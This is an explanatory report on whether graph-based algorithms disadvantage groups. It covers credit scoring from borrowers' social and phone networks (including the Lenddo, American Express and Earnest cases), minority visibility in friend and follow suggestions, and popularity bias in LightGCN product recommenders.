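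Suppose people start with ten friends on average and become selective enough to halve that number, so that $\lambda = 4$. With $c = 1$, precision falls from 6 to 5. With more reliable records, at $c = 4$, it rises from 12 to 14. In general, selectivity makes scores more accurate only if $\lambda$ is less than $c^2$, so it always makes them less accurate when $c$ is 1 or lower. The value of $c$ is low in markets where most people have thin files, and lenders in those markets have the most reason to look at connections.

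Wei and colleagues then simplify the model to two types of people, good and bad risks. In one of their numerical examples, signals are wrong 40% of the time. Two people of the same type who meet always become friends, while a good and a bad risk who meet become friends 60% of the time. An applicant's own bad signal multiplies the odds that she is a bad risk by 1.5, and each friend's bad signal multiplies them by about 1.1. Bad signals from four friends therefore count about as much as one of her own.

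Bad risks now have a reason to avoid one another, since a friendship between them can make both look worse. If good risks also want credit, they avoid bad risks even more strongly, because they can more easily make other friends. As a result, having few friends becomes a bad sign in itself. Bad risks get the best scores when they are moderately selective about befriending one another, because accepting every other bad risk lowers their scores, and so does rejecting so many that they become isolated.

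The model also allows for a benefit, since people may work harder to become creditworthy if their friends are doing the same and the friends' progress makes their own effort more rewarding. In one example with two stable situations, four bad risks each have a 20% chance of becoming a good risk if none of them are friends, and a 50% chance if all of them are. This result depends on the assumption that friends' efforts reinforce each other. When people mainly prefer friends of their own type, having many friends who make little effort can discourage them from trying.

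Wei and colleagues have no data on whether borrowers drop friends or work harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information*, study a version in which people choose new connections based on published scores, so each round of scores shapes the network used for the next. They find that using the network still improves precision, but their evidence is also limited to theory and simulation.

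### Do contacts predict default?

Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues (2020) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring*. They combined records from a bank and a phone company in the same unnamed country, covering more than two million bank customers and calls among almost 90 million phone numbers. They predicted which of about 22,000 customers who received a credit card in 2015 would default, defined as making at least three late payments within a year. Just under 5% of these customers defaulted.

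Two people were connected if they had shared a call of at least five seconds in the three months before the card was issued. The researchers counted how many of each customer's direct contacts had fallen behind on payments. They also used two methods that spread risk through the wider network. One, personalised PageRank, gives a starting risk score to people known to be behind on payments, then passes that risk from person to person along the calls. Each round adds back some of the original risk at its source, much as Wei and colleagues' formula keeps returning to a person's own signal.

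The table shows results for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Profit is the estimated total for the customers in the test set.

| Information used | AUC | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and demographic data | 0.899 | $613,628 |
| Calling behaviour | 0.870 | $619,328 |
| Direct contacts' arrears | 0.770 | $496,445 |
| Arrears spread by personalised PageRank | 0.834 | $613,100 |
| Arrears spread by the second method | 0.806 | $573,530 |
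| Bank and demographic data, calling behaviour | 0.923 | $581,912 |
| Calling behaviour and all measures of arrears | 0.915 | $530,940 |
| Everything | 0.922 | $570,690 |

Contacts' arrears clearly help to predict default when the lender knows nothing else. But adding all three measures of arrears to bank data and calling behaviour (how often, when and for how long a customer made and received calls) left the AUC essentially unchanged, at 0.922 with the measures and 0.923 without them. For a lender with both phone and bank data, this study gives little reason to examine the finances of a customer's contacts.

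The model based on calling behaviour produced the highest profit, but its lead over the model based on bank and demographic data was less than 1%. That difference could easily be chance, because the test set contained only about 300 defaulters. Profit also depended on how many applicants each model rejected, and on the assumptions that the lender earns 5% on a good customer and loses 80% of the outstanding balance on a bad one.

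The accuracy figures also need to be replicated. With all features included, logistic regression, the industry's usual method, had an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the random forest. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues suggest that logistic regression cannot capture complex patterns in the data. Yet in their review of earlier research, they report that newer methods usually offer only marginal gains over it.

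Defaulters in this network were only weakly clustered. Ties between defaulters and non-defaulters were 19% rarer than expected by chance, which Óskarsdóttir and colleagues take as evidence of homophily. But ties between two defaulters were also 13% rarer than expected, which suggests that defaulters had fewer contacts overall. If they had 19% fewer and connected at random, ties between two defaulters would be about 34% rarer. The actual figure of 13% suggests some clustering, but much less than the regional homophily of the Pokec graphs.

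Earlier studies reviewed by Óskarsdóttir and colleagues also found that connections can predict repayment. On a peer-to-peer lending site, borrowers with online friends who had not defaulted were less likely to default themselves, although a later study warned that people can manipulate such ties. In microfinance, links between Facebook friends who interacted were more useful for prediction than links between friends who did not. A constructed graph, which linked people who merely behaved alike, was more useful than either kind of friendship.

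None of this shows whether scoring borrowers by their connections widens gaps between groups. The work of Óskarsdóttir and colleagues supports the claim that connections can predict default, but they report no approval or error rates by group, even though their data include customers' age and marital status. The German and Credit benchmarks cannot answer the question either, because their edges are not real relationships.

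### The case for scoring people without a credit history

The best argument for using such data is that many people are refused credit because lenders know too little about them. Young people and recent immigrants have often had no chance to build a credit record. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), which reprints a Federal Reserve overview from October 2025, also describes "invisible primes", people who have low scores and short credit histories but are unlikely to default.

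Suppose 100 people with little credit history apply for loans, 60 of them would repay, and the lender needs at least 75% of its borrowers to repay. If it cannot tell the applicants apart, it refuses them all. Now suppose the lender uses information about their contacts to divide them into two groups of 50, with 40 people who would repay in the first and 20 in the second. It can approve the first group, where 80% would repay. Forty people who would repay now get loans, and nobody loses one because all the applicants would otherwise have been refused.

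The fairness measures can make this improvement look like a harm. If 40 people in the approved half belong to group A and 10 to group B, and the groups are equal in size, the approval rates are 80% and 20%. The demographic parity gap rises from zero to 60 points, even though ten people in group B are better off and none are worse off. Comparing the new approval rates without considering the earlier refusals would miss this. However, the 20 reliable people in the second half still get no loan, and the lender now refuses them because of other people's behaviour.

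This defence is weaker when a lender uses contacts to judge people who would otherwise qualify, since some of them will then lose credit. It also depends on whether the lender could have helped the same people with other information.

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2019) suggests that a lender could often use phone records to predict who will repay. The study followed 7,068 customers of a phone company in a middle-income South American country where only 34% of adults had bank accounts but 89% of households had mobile phones. The company moved these customers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, in effect giving each of them about $30 of credit a month, and 11% defaulted. It had deliberately accepted people with good, bad and missing credit records, so the study could test its predictions on many people whom a cautious lender would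 have turned away.

From call and text records, Björkegren and Grissen computed about 5,500 measures of behaviour, such as how regularly people used their phones and how far they travelled. They counted each person's contacts and measured how communication was spread among them, but left out who the contacts were because they were "hesitant to suggest that a person's lending prospects should be affected by their contacts".

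The phone data predicted default well without that information. Models based on phone use had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76 among people with a credit file, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on the file. The phone models did about equally well among people without a file, at 0.63 to 0.77. If the company had accepted the better-scoring half of people with files, 9.7% would have defaulted under the best credit-file model and 8.3% under the most cautious phone model. Applying that phone model's cutoff to people without files gave a default rate of 6.6%.

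The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained the models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, as a lender would have to do. In that test, the phone models had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.64, and the credit-file models 0.55 to 0.58. The loans were also small and tied to a phone service, so the results may not apply to a mortgage or a car loan. Even so, the company later introduced a similar scoring system. Lending based on phone data has also become common elsewhere. By 2018, 27% of Kenya's population had taken out a digital loan, according to figures cited by Björkegren and Grissen.

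These results support using phone records to reach people without credit files, but not judging them by their contacts' debts. The main comparisons are between people with and without credit files, so they do not show whether the phone models approve men and women, or different ethnic groups, at similar rates. Gender and age were both only weakly correlated with repayment.

The Federal Reserve overview describes financial data, such as the money entering and leaving an applicant's bank account, as a more promising alternative than nonfinancial data, including education and people's "digital footprint". For the woman with a steady job, a few months of salary payments would be more direct evidence than her contacts' missed payments. But this option is not available to the many people who have no bank account.

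Óskarsdóttir and colleagues propose a compromise in which lenders use network data only to raise scores. They say it is unfair discrimination to refuse people because of their social network, and recommend a neutral score wherever the data would count against someone. This would protect the applicant with the unreliable friend in the first example, whose score would be 0 instead of −1. But the other applicant would still get +1, so the rule would only halve the difference between two people with identical records. If the lender can make only a limited number of loans, raising one person's score can still lead to another person being refused.

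### Which lenders have used social connections?

Lenddo, which lent in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines, is the best-known example. According to Wei and colleagues, it scanned applicants' accounts, such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn, and sometimes their phone activity, with their consent. Salon's *Your Facebook friends can affect your credit score* (2013), citing CNN Money, reported that Lenddo lowered applicants' scores if their Facebook friends had been late in repaying it, especially if the applicants interacted with those friends often.

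Lenddo also used these connections to collect debts. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it told borrowers' Facebook friends about missed payments, and the friends' own scores could suffer if the borrower failed to repay. This gave people a direct financial reason to avoid friends who might default, which is close to the behaviour that Wei and colleagues model. By January 2015, Lenddo had stopped lending and was scoring people for other companies, according to a Tech in Asia report cited on a Harvard website.

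Other companies were using related data around the same time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why your Facebook profile may be more important than your credit score* mentions one firm that judged loan risk from phone activity and another, Affirm, that used social data to raise young people's scores. The descriptions are too brief to show whether either company considered the finances of a customer's contacts.

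It is much less clear whether any lender used a GNN to approve or refuse consumer loans in 2025 or 2026. Lenders seldom publish their scoring models, and a company that says it uses "AI" or "network data" may mean many things. The two best-documented American cases of judgement by association involved no known GNN, but they are relevant because both lenders judged individuals partly by the behaviour of people who used the same shop or attended the same college.

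### Judged by other shoppers

In October 2008, Kevin Johnson, a business owner in Atlanta, found that American Express had cut his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. He said he had never paid late, and his credit score was 764 out of 850. American Express wrote to him that other customers who had used their cards where he recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express". The company would not tell him which shops it meant, according to ABC News' *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009). It told ABC that the main reason for any such cut was a customer's level of debt.

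Two days after the broadcast, American Express said it had stopped using shopping patterns in its model. It acknowledged that the patterns had been a "contributing factor" in some credit limit reductions but said it had never cut a limit for this reason alone (Cuomo and Shaylor, second *'GMA' Gets Answers* article, 2009).

In graph terms, Johnson was connected to other customers through the shops they had in common. Information about their repayments reached his account in two steps, from customer to shop and from shop to customer. A two-layer GNN could combine the same information, but the case predates the GCN by eight years and there is no evidence that American Express used anything similar. Sharing a large shop is also a much weaker connection than friendship. Johnson suspected the cause was a single visit to a Walmart, which he would have shared with thousands of other customers.

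The case led Congress to ask how common such practices were, and the Federal Reserve answered in its *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*. It required 175 card issuers, including the 100 largest, to complete a survey. Six issuers had cut limits partly because of where or how customers used their cards, or which company provided their mortgage. About 320,000 cardholders lost some credit in this way between November 2007 and November 2009.

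For 90,388 of them, the stated reasons included the identity of a merchant. These were less than 1% of the 13.8 million cardholders whose accounts could be reviewed this way, and no issuer was still using merchant identity in November 2009. The survey does not show how many issuers judged merchants by other customers' repayments, as American Express had done. A lender might also treat a merchant as a warning sign because of what it sells.

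The Federal Reserve could not determine whether these practices affected minorities more, because US rules prevented card issuers from collecting data on customers' race. It did link a separate sample of credit records to race and income. Consumerist's *Credit Cards Limits Reduced Based On What You Bought* (2010) noted that minority cardholders were more likely than white ones to have their limits reduced, whatever the reason. But since so few reductions involved these practices, the Federal Reserve concluded that it could not attribute the difference to them.

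### Judged by other students

The second case does include an allegation of racial disparity. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One claim concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default among a college's former students, which the US Department of Education publishes.

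Earnest used this rate in its model for refinancing student loans until September 2017, so an applicant's score depended partly on whether other people from the same college had repaid their loans. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, in both approval rates and loan terms. The allegations do not include the size of these differences. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission or a court finding.

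The model that originally used the default rate was a "scorecard", for which people at Earnest chose the variables and weights, although the announcement emphasises AI. As described earlier, an average over thousands of former students still mainly reflects differences between colleges, including in their students' family wealth and job prospects. If colleges also differ in racial composition, a lender that never sees an applicant's race can still treat racial groups differently.

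A college default rate is a cruder measure than a set of personal contacts, because everyone from the same college gets the same value. Borrowers also have less control over it, because they cannot change where they studied, whereas the borrowers in Wei and colleagues' model can drop a friend and a cardholder can change shops.

A rejected applicant might not learn that other former students' defaults had counted against her. When Earnest's staff rejected applications by hand, they chose the reasons from a menu. According to the state, some versions of that menu left out educational variables used by the model, and staff who could not find the real reason chose another. If that is correct, Earnest could have rejected someone partly because of those defaults and given her a different reason.

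## Who becomes visible when a platform recommends people to connect with?

When a platform suggests people to follow or befriend, a minority group can appear in less or more than its share of the suggestions, depending mainly on how strongly members of each group tend to connect with one another. The evidence is more consistent for individuals, with those who already have many connections tending to appear in the most suggestions. Most of this evidence comes from network models and simulations, and the best study of a live platform examined popularity, not race, sex or age.

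### How a platform chooses whom to suggest

Computer scientists call this kind of recommendation link prediction because each suggestion is a guess about a missing edge in the network. The platform first lists people the user isn't connected to, usually contacts of the user's contacts. It then scores each candidate and shows the user the few with the highest scores.

The simplest score counts mutual contacts. The Adamic–Adar index weights each mutual contact by $1/\ln d$, where $d$ is that contact's degree, and adds up the weights. Contacts with more connections count less because sharing a friend who knows many people is weak evidence of a connection. A random-walk score is the probability of reaching the candidate by stepping from the user to one of her contacts at random, then to one of that person's contacts at random.

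These scores can rank the same people differently. Suppose a user has five contacts. Two of them, with five contacts each, are also connected to Ana. The other three, with 500 contacts each, are also connected to Ben. Ben scores higher on mutual contacts (three to two), but Ana scores higher on the Adamic–Adar index (1.24 to 0.48) and the random walk (8% to 0.12%).

A GNN can score candidates too. It multiplies two users' representations number by number, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

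Popular people have an advantage under all of these methods. Someone with 100 contacts lies at the end of far more two-step paths than someone with ten. The Adamic–Adar index gives popular people less weight as shared contacts, but it doesn't lower their scores as candidates for recommendation.

### The dyadic parity gap

Researchers who study fairness in link prediction mostly compare pairs of people. Write $g(i,j)$ for the predicted probability of an edge between users $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ for user $i$'s group. *FairWire* gives the usual measure, here called the dyadic parity gap:

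$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[g(i,j)\mid s_i=s_j]-\mathbb{E}[g(i,j)\mid s_i\neq s_j]\,\big|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over pairs of users. If the average prediction is 3% for same-group pairs and 1% for cross-group pairs, the gap is two percentage points.

The argument for closing the gap is that suggestions change the network on which later suggestions are based. *FairWire* warns that dense connections within an ethnic group lead to more suggestions within that group, which may increase segregation. This matters most on a professional network, where people hear about jobs from their contacts.

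On other platforms a large gap can be harmless or even desirable. If the sensitive attribute is age, closing the gap would mean suggesting adults to teenagers as readily as other teenagers. Recent immigrants may join a network to find people who speak their language. *Stronger together?* (2024), an analysis of homophily among minorities, notes that ties between similar people reinforce a sense of community but limit access to opportunities elsewhere.

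A gap of zero is also a demanding target. In *FairWire*'s analysis, the bias from the graph's structure disappears when each group divides its links between its own members and outsiders in proportion to their numbers. For a 20% minority, that means four links to outsiders for every link to another member, and many people would not choose such a network.

A gap of zero does not guarantee that both groups are visible either. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the average prediction is 4% for two members of A, 2% for a mixed pair and 0% for two members of B. Same-group pairs then average 2%, the same as mixed pairs, so the gap is zero. But if every pair has the average prediction for its type, members of A are the best candidates for everyone, including members of B, and the platform never suggests anyone from B.

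### How a minority's share can fall or rise

The next example measures visibility as the share of suggestions that name a minority member. A network has 100 users, 20 of them in a minority, and each user follows ten others. The platform picks each suggestion by a two-step random walk along these follows.

In the first row of the table, each majority user follows one minority member and each minority user follows five. The minority receives 80 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 180 of the 1,000 follows, or 18%. The probability that a walk ends at a minority member is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 14% for a majority user and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 30% for a minority user. Averaged over all users, the minority gets 17% of suggestions, less than its 20% share of the population. The calculation ignores walks that lead back to the user or to someone the user already follows.

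| Minority members among the ten people a majority user follows | Minority members among the ten people a minority user follows | Minority's share of follows | Minority's share of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18% | 17% |
| 1 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 24% | 27% |
| 2 | 6 | 28% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 2 | 36% | 33% |

Whether a minority gains or loses visibility depends on who follows whom. If majority members slightly prefer to follow one another, the minority loses visibility unless its own members follow one another much more than chance would predict. If majority members follow people regardless of group, a minority whose members prefer to follow one another gains visibility. A minority loses visibility when its members mostly follow outsiders, and gains the most when outsiders prefer to follow its members.

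A short formula explains the third column. Write $s_m$ and $s_M$ for the minority's and majority's shares of users. Define each group's homophily, $h_m$ or $h_M$, as the share of its follows that stay within the group minus the group's share of users. This is the measure used by Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*. If everyone follows equally many people, the minority's share of follows is

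$$s_m + s_m h_m - s_M h_M.$$

The minority therefore receives more than its share only if $s_m h_m$ exceeds $s_M h_M$. For a 20% minority, $h_m$ must be more than four times $h_M$. In the second row, the majority's homophily is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.4, so the minority's higher homophily exactly offsets its smaller size.

An overall share can also hide differences in who sees whom. In that same row, the minority gets exactly 20% of all suggestions, but 15% of those shown to majority users and 40% of those shown to minority users. If most employers belong to the majority, the 15% matters more.

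Platforms make this worse by showing the top-ranked candidates instead of drawing them at random. In the first row, a majority user's walk has about a 1.1% chance of ending at any particular majority member and a 0.7% chance of ending at any particular minority member. If members of each group were otherwise identical, the majority user's list would contain no minority members. Minority users would see only one another, yet the minority's overall share of recommendations would still be a proportional 20%.

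### Rankings in network models and real networks

In *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018) studied how many links people accumulate, which affects how often platforms recommend them. They built a mathematical model of a growing network and compared it with four real networks, but did not test a recommender system.

In the model, newcomers prefer members who already have many links (preferential attachment). They also weight members of their own group by $h$ and members of the other group by $1-h$, so $h = 0.5$ means no group preference. Karimi and colleagues derive an equation for the minority's share of all links, counting both ends of each link. For a 20% minority, the share is 50% at $h = 0$ (when people link only to the other group), 41% at $h = 0.2$, 20% at $h = 0.5$ and 16% at $h = 0.8$. It returns to 20% at $h = 1$, because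 the groups are completely separate and no longer compete for links. But in simulations of how news spreads, information from the majority never reaches the minority at $h = 1$.

The real networks follow this pattern, though only one provides much evidence about a disadvantaged group. The smaller group had more than its share of the best-connected positions in a Brazilian network of sex workers and clients, and on a dating site where most links crossed groups. Women, who made up 63,356 of 280,200 scientists in a collaboration network, had slightly less than their share. Karimi and colleagues found severe under-representation only in a citation network of 1,853 physics papers.

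In this model both groups have the same preference for their own members. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) varied each group's preference separately. The study generated networks of 2,000 users with one-way follows, then ranked the users with PageRank and with a version of Who to Follow, Twitter's suggestion feature. Both algorithms reduced the minority's share of the top ranks when the majority preferred its own members, and increased it when the majority preferred outsiders. In a statistical analysis of the PageRank results, the majority's preference was about twice as important as the minority's in explaining the imbalance, and the size of the minority mattered little.

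Showing users a longer list is unlikely to help. If the minority was underrepresented in the top 5%, it usually remained underrepresented even when the list covered most of the network.

The same study includes four real networks, one of which consists of links between Wikipedia pages about 3,159 American politicians. Pages about women make up 15% of these pages but receive about 11% of all links and only 9% of the links from pages about men. A model combining popularity and homophily best reproduced the PageRank results for this network and for a network of political blogs. For the citation and retweet networks, a model based on popularity alone fitted better.

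The two studies appear to give minorities conflicting advice. Karimi and colleagues recommend more links between groups, while Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that minorities facing a homophilic majority should link more among themselves. The advice differs because the studies hold different things fixed. In the model with equal preferences, more mixing by both groups helps the minority. If the majority will not change, a minority can still raise its ranking by following its own members. *Stronger together?* describes a risk of this strategy, a "homophily trap" in which more ties within a minority reduce its members' opportunities in the network.

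### Women on Instagram

The best-known study of gender and connection recommendations, by Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau (2018), simulated recommendations on a real network. The researchers collected likes and comments among about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the research, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), the data came from before Instagram introduced suggested accounts. The researchers could therefore observe a network that such suggestions had not yet shaped, then calculate whom two common methods would recommend.

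The table gives women's share of users at each stage, based on figures in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), Columbia University's account of the study. Martineau describes some of these figures as percentages of all women, but they are almost certainly shares of users, because the men's and women's figures add up to 100%.

| Group of users | Women's share |
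|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | 54% |
| Users with at least ten likes or comments | 48% |
| Users with at least ten recommendations, Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| Users with at least ten recommendations, random walk | 30% |
| Most recommended users, Adamic–Adar | 26% |
| Most recommended users, random walk | 28% |

Sources conflict on how well women were represented at the very top before the recommendations. Martineau reports that women made up 54% of the 0.1% of users with the most engagement, and NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* gives 52%. But Stoica's own lecture slides describe women as increasingly underrepresented among more popular accounts, as does The Morning Paper. The sources agree much more closely that women received only about a quarter of the recommendations at the top.

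Women were the majority here, so being outnumbered cannot explain their small share. The researchers attribute it to a difference in homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for how much people posted, but differences in what they posted could still contribute to it.

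These ratios are too small for average behaviour alone to explain the result. Applying the two-step calculation above to them gives women 49–53% of all suggestions, depending on whether the ratios already account for there being more women. The large difference must come from how suggestions concentrate on a few accounts. Popular accounts attract further attention, so a small advantage can compound, and men's lead grows among the more popular accounts even if the average man gains little.

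In the researchers' mathematical model of this compounding, newcomers link to existing members partly by copying other people's links, and they sometimes reject members of the other group. The minority's share of links settles below its share of the population, and lower still when some newcomers use two-step suggestions. Links per person are distributed differently in each group, so the disparity widens among the most popular members. Fabbri and colleagues object that the theory needs strong assumptions, including that the groups' links are already unequal. The theory also concerns a numerical minority, but women were not a minority on Instagram.

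The study shows that two standard methods would have favoured men on a real network, but not what Instagram's own system later recommended or whether users accepted its suggestions.

### Why GNNs favour people with many links

GNN recommenders can favour popular people because of the way a GCN weights neighbours. Suppose a user has $d$ contacts, and all of them have degree $m$ and similar features. As described earlier, each contact's features enter the sum with a weight of about $1/\sqrt{dm}$. Adding up $d$ of them gives

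$$d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{dm}}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

A person with four times as many contacts gets a representation with numbers twice as large. The link score multiplies two users' representations, so it grows with $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the users' numbers of contacts.

*Networked Inequality*, by Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, proves a more general version for pairs within the same social group, counting only links inside that group. The result requires that the groups be nearly separate and that people within each group be well connected. For a user with nine links inside the group, a candidate with 25 such links then scores $\sqrt{9\times 25}=15$, and one with four scores $\sqrt{9\times 4}=6$. The better-connected candidate's score is 2.5 times as high, even if both have the same interests.

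This can disadvantage women even when every suggestion stays within one field. In the paper's invented example of a collaboration network, men in computer science average three links within the field and women average 1.25. If everyone had exactly their group's average, a man's score would be about 1.5 times a woman's. The dyadic parity gap does not capture this because it compares pairs within a group with pairs across groups, and does not measure how links are distributed inside each group.

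Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on ten real networks, including citation, collaboration and social networks, with ten training runs each. The degree-based formula predicted the GCN's scores well on most of them. It was less accurate for pairs of people with few links and for pairs with very high scores, apparently because the GCN's scores for these pairs depended more on the people's features.

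According to the same theory, plain averaging over neighbours should remove the effect, because the average does not grow with the number of contacts. Subramonian and colleagues measured the average difference in predicted link probability between two subgroups of the same social group on three datasets, and found that plain averaging did not make predictions more equal.

| Dataset | GCN with square-root weighting | GCN with plain averaging |
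|---|---|---|
| Basketball players (NBA) | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Citations (DBLP-Fairness) | 14.5 points | 22.1 points |
| German | 4.5 points | 8.7 points |

The gap was larger with plain averaging in every test, though the difference for the basketball players is small enough that it could be noise. The result for German has little bearing on suggestions because its graph was constructed. All these tests measure predictions at one moment, so they do not show whether popular people's advantage grows as users respond.

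### The feedback loop

When a user accepts a suggestion, the platform records a new link and uses it in the next round of suggestions. The person who gained the link is now at the end of more two-step paths, so an initial advantage can grow without anyone's preferences changing.

*The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, an earlier study by Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, examined a single round of recommendations. In the later study, Fabbri and colleagues simulated 20 rounds. They began with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, in which an edge meant that one user had posted on another's wall. They divided the users by age, with a cutoff of 16, and the minority group was 30% of users. They then relabelled users and rewired edges to vary group sizes and homophily, so most of their results concern partly artificial networks.

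In each round, a random fifth of the users received three suggestions each and accepted one on average. The researchers compared the Adamic–Adar index, a random choice among friends of friends, and two more elaborate methods, SALSA and collaborative filtering. SALSA is a random-walk method that Twitter used as a basis for Who to Follow, and collaborative filtering is common in product recommendation.

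A minority that preferred its own members received more than its share of suggestions under every method. This advantage grew quickly and then levelled off with collaborative filtering, but was still growing after 20 rounds with SALSA. A minority that mostly linked to outsiders received less than its share, and the shortfall grew slightly over time.

The advantage persisted even when both groups were homophilic. This seems to contradict Karimi and colleagues, but the formula given earlier resolves the apparent conflict. Both groups in that network sent 90% of their links to their own members, but the minority was only 30% of users, so its homophily was 0.6 and the majority's was 0.2. If both groups were equally active, the minority would receive 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 34% of links.

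This benefit is weaker than it sounds because Fabbri and colleagues count every suggestion equally, no matter who sees it. By the two-step calculation, the minority would make up 37% of all suggestions in this network but only 18% of those that majority users see. Much of the minority's extra exposure would be to other minority users.

The study is also inconsistent about how homophily and the minority's size affect the disparity. According to the abstract, homophily determines how fast the disparity grows and the minority's size determines how large it becomes. The discussion of the detailed results gives nearly the opposite account, so neither claim is reliable.

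The algorithms favored popular individuals more consistently. Inequality in the number of links grew within both groups in every network, fastest with SALSA and collaborative filtering. In one network with a small homophilic minority, the 1% of minority members with the most links received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. A minority can therefore gain visibility as a group while most of its members gain little.

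The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of these changes. Each selected user accepts one suggestion per round, so 20 rounds add about two million links to a network that began with 2.8 million. Users form new connections only through suggestions and never remove any. They also ignore group membership when accepting suggestions, even though they are assumed to have built a homophilic network in the first place.

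### What happened on Twitter

Evidence from Twitter supports the claim that suggestions favour popular people. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) examined the platform's network around mid-2010, when it introduced Who to Follow. Because the feature appeared abruptly, they could compare how accounts gained followers before and after. Users at every level of popularity benefited, but the most popular gained considerably more than average.

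If a platform suggests people in proportion to their followers, an account with ten times as many followers as another gains ten times as many new ones, and the ratio between them stays the same. For suggestions to increase inequality, popular accounts must have been growing more slowly than that beforehand. Su and colleagues found that without suggestions, an account's growth rose less than proportionally with its popularity, which gave smaller accounts a chance to catch up. The new feature reduced that chance. Users were also more likely to accept suggestions of popular people, perhaps because they recognised the names.

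The Twitter study measures users' popularity but not their group membership, so it cannot confirm the findings about women or minorities. Karimi and colleagues cite separate research in which white men were over-represented among Twitter's most-followed users, but follower counts alone do not measure how much of that was due to suggestions. A platform could measure this by withholding suggestions from a random sample of users and comparing the demographics of the accounts they follow with those of the accounts other users follow.

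## Do graph-based product and media recommenders serve some users worse than others?

On public benchmarks, graph-based recommenders predict the choices of some age and gender groups less well than those of others, with gaps of up to about a fifth of the average score on the film and music data. There is little evidence that the graph causes these gaps, because recommenders without a graph learn from the same purchases and ratings. There is stronger evidence that the graph tends to favour popular items, which harms a social group when that group's tastes or products are concentrated among less popular items.

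The nodes in these graphs are users and items, and an edge means that a user bought, watched or rated an item. No edge joins two users, so users influence each other's recommendations only through items they have in common.

### How LightGCN makes a suggestion

He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, reduced the GCN to little more than neighbourhood aggregation. Their model knows nothing about a user's age or a film's genre. Every user and item starts with a list of numbers, and these lists are all that training adjusts. In each round, a user's new list is a weighted sum of the lists of the items they chose, and an item's new list is a weighted sum of its users' lists:

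$$e_u' = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i}{\sqrt{d_u d_i}}, \qquad e_i' = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{e_u}{\sqrt{d_i d_u}}$$

Here $e_u$ and $e_i$ are the lists for user $u$ and item $i$, $N_u$ and $N_i$ are their neighbours, and $d_u$ and $d_i$ are their degrees. After about three rounds, the model averages each starting list with the lists from every round. To score an item for a user, it multiplies their final lists number by number and adds the products. It then suggests the highest-scoring items that the user has not chosen.

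Suppose four people each watched two of four films.

| | Hit film | Thriller 1 | Thriller 2 | Tamil drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | yes | yes | | |
| Beth | yes | yes | | |
| Carl | yes | | yes | |
| Dina | yes | | | yes |

In the first round, the hit film takes in numbers from all four viewers, and the Tamil drama takes in numbers only from Dina. In the second round, Dina's list is built from those two films, so it now contains some of the other viewers' numbers. He and colleagues show that user $v$ contributes to user $u$ with weight

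$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \sum_{\text{shared items } i} \frac{1}{d_i}.$$

Dina and Adam share only the hit film, which has four viewers, so his weight in her list is ½ × ¼ = 12.5%. Her own weight is ½ × (¼ + 1) = 62.5%.

| List after two rounds | From Adam | From Beth | From Carl | From Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam or Beth | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Carl | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
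| Dina | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Adam's list depends on Beth's starting numbers as much as on his own, which helps the model suggest to one of them what the other enjoyed. The model has no similar user to draw on for Dina. Suppose the first number in each list represents a taste for thrillers and the second a taste for Tamil films, with Dina starting at (0, 1) and the others at (1, 0). After two rounds, Dina is at (0.375, 0.625) and the others are at (0.875, 0.125), so her numbers have moved three times as far as theirs.

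Suppose the service now scores two new films for Dina, a thriller represented by (1, 0) and a Tamil film represented by (0, 1). The thriller scores 0.375 and the Tamil film scores 0.625, so the Tamil film still ranks higher. But popular items tend to have larger numbers in their lists, for the same reason that popular people did in the friend suggestions described earlier. If the thriller is popular and its list is (2, 0), it scores 0.75 and ranks above the Tamil film.

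The actual pull is usually weaker, because LightGCN also averages in Dina's starting list, which training can adjust to compensate. The pull also depends on shared items. If Dina had watched only Tamil films that the others hadn't seen, two rounds would have brought in nothing from the others.

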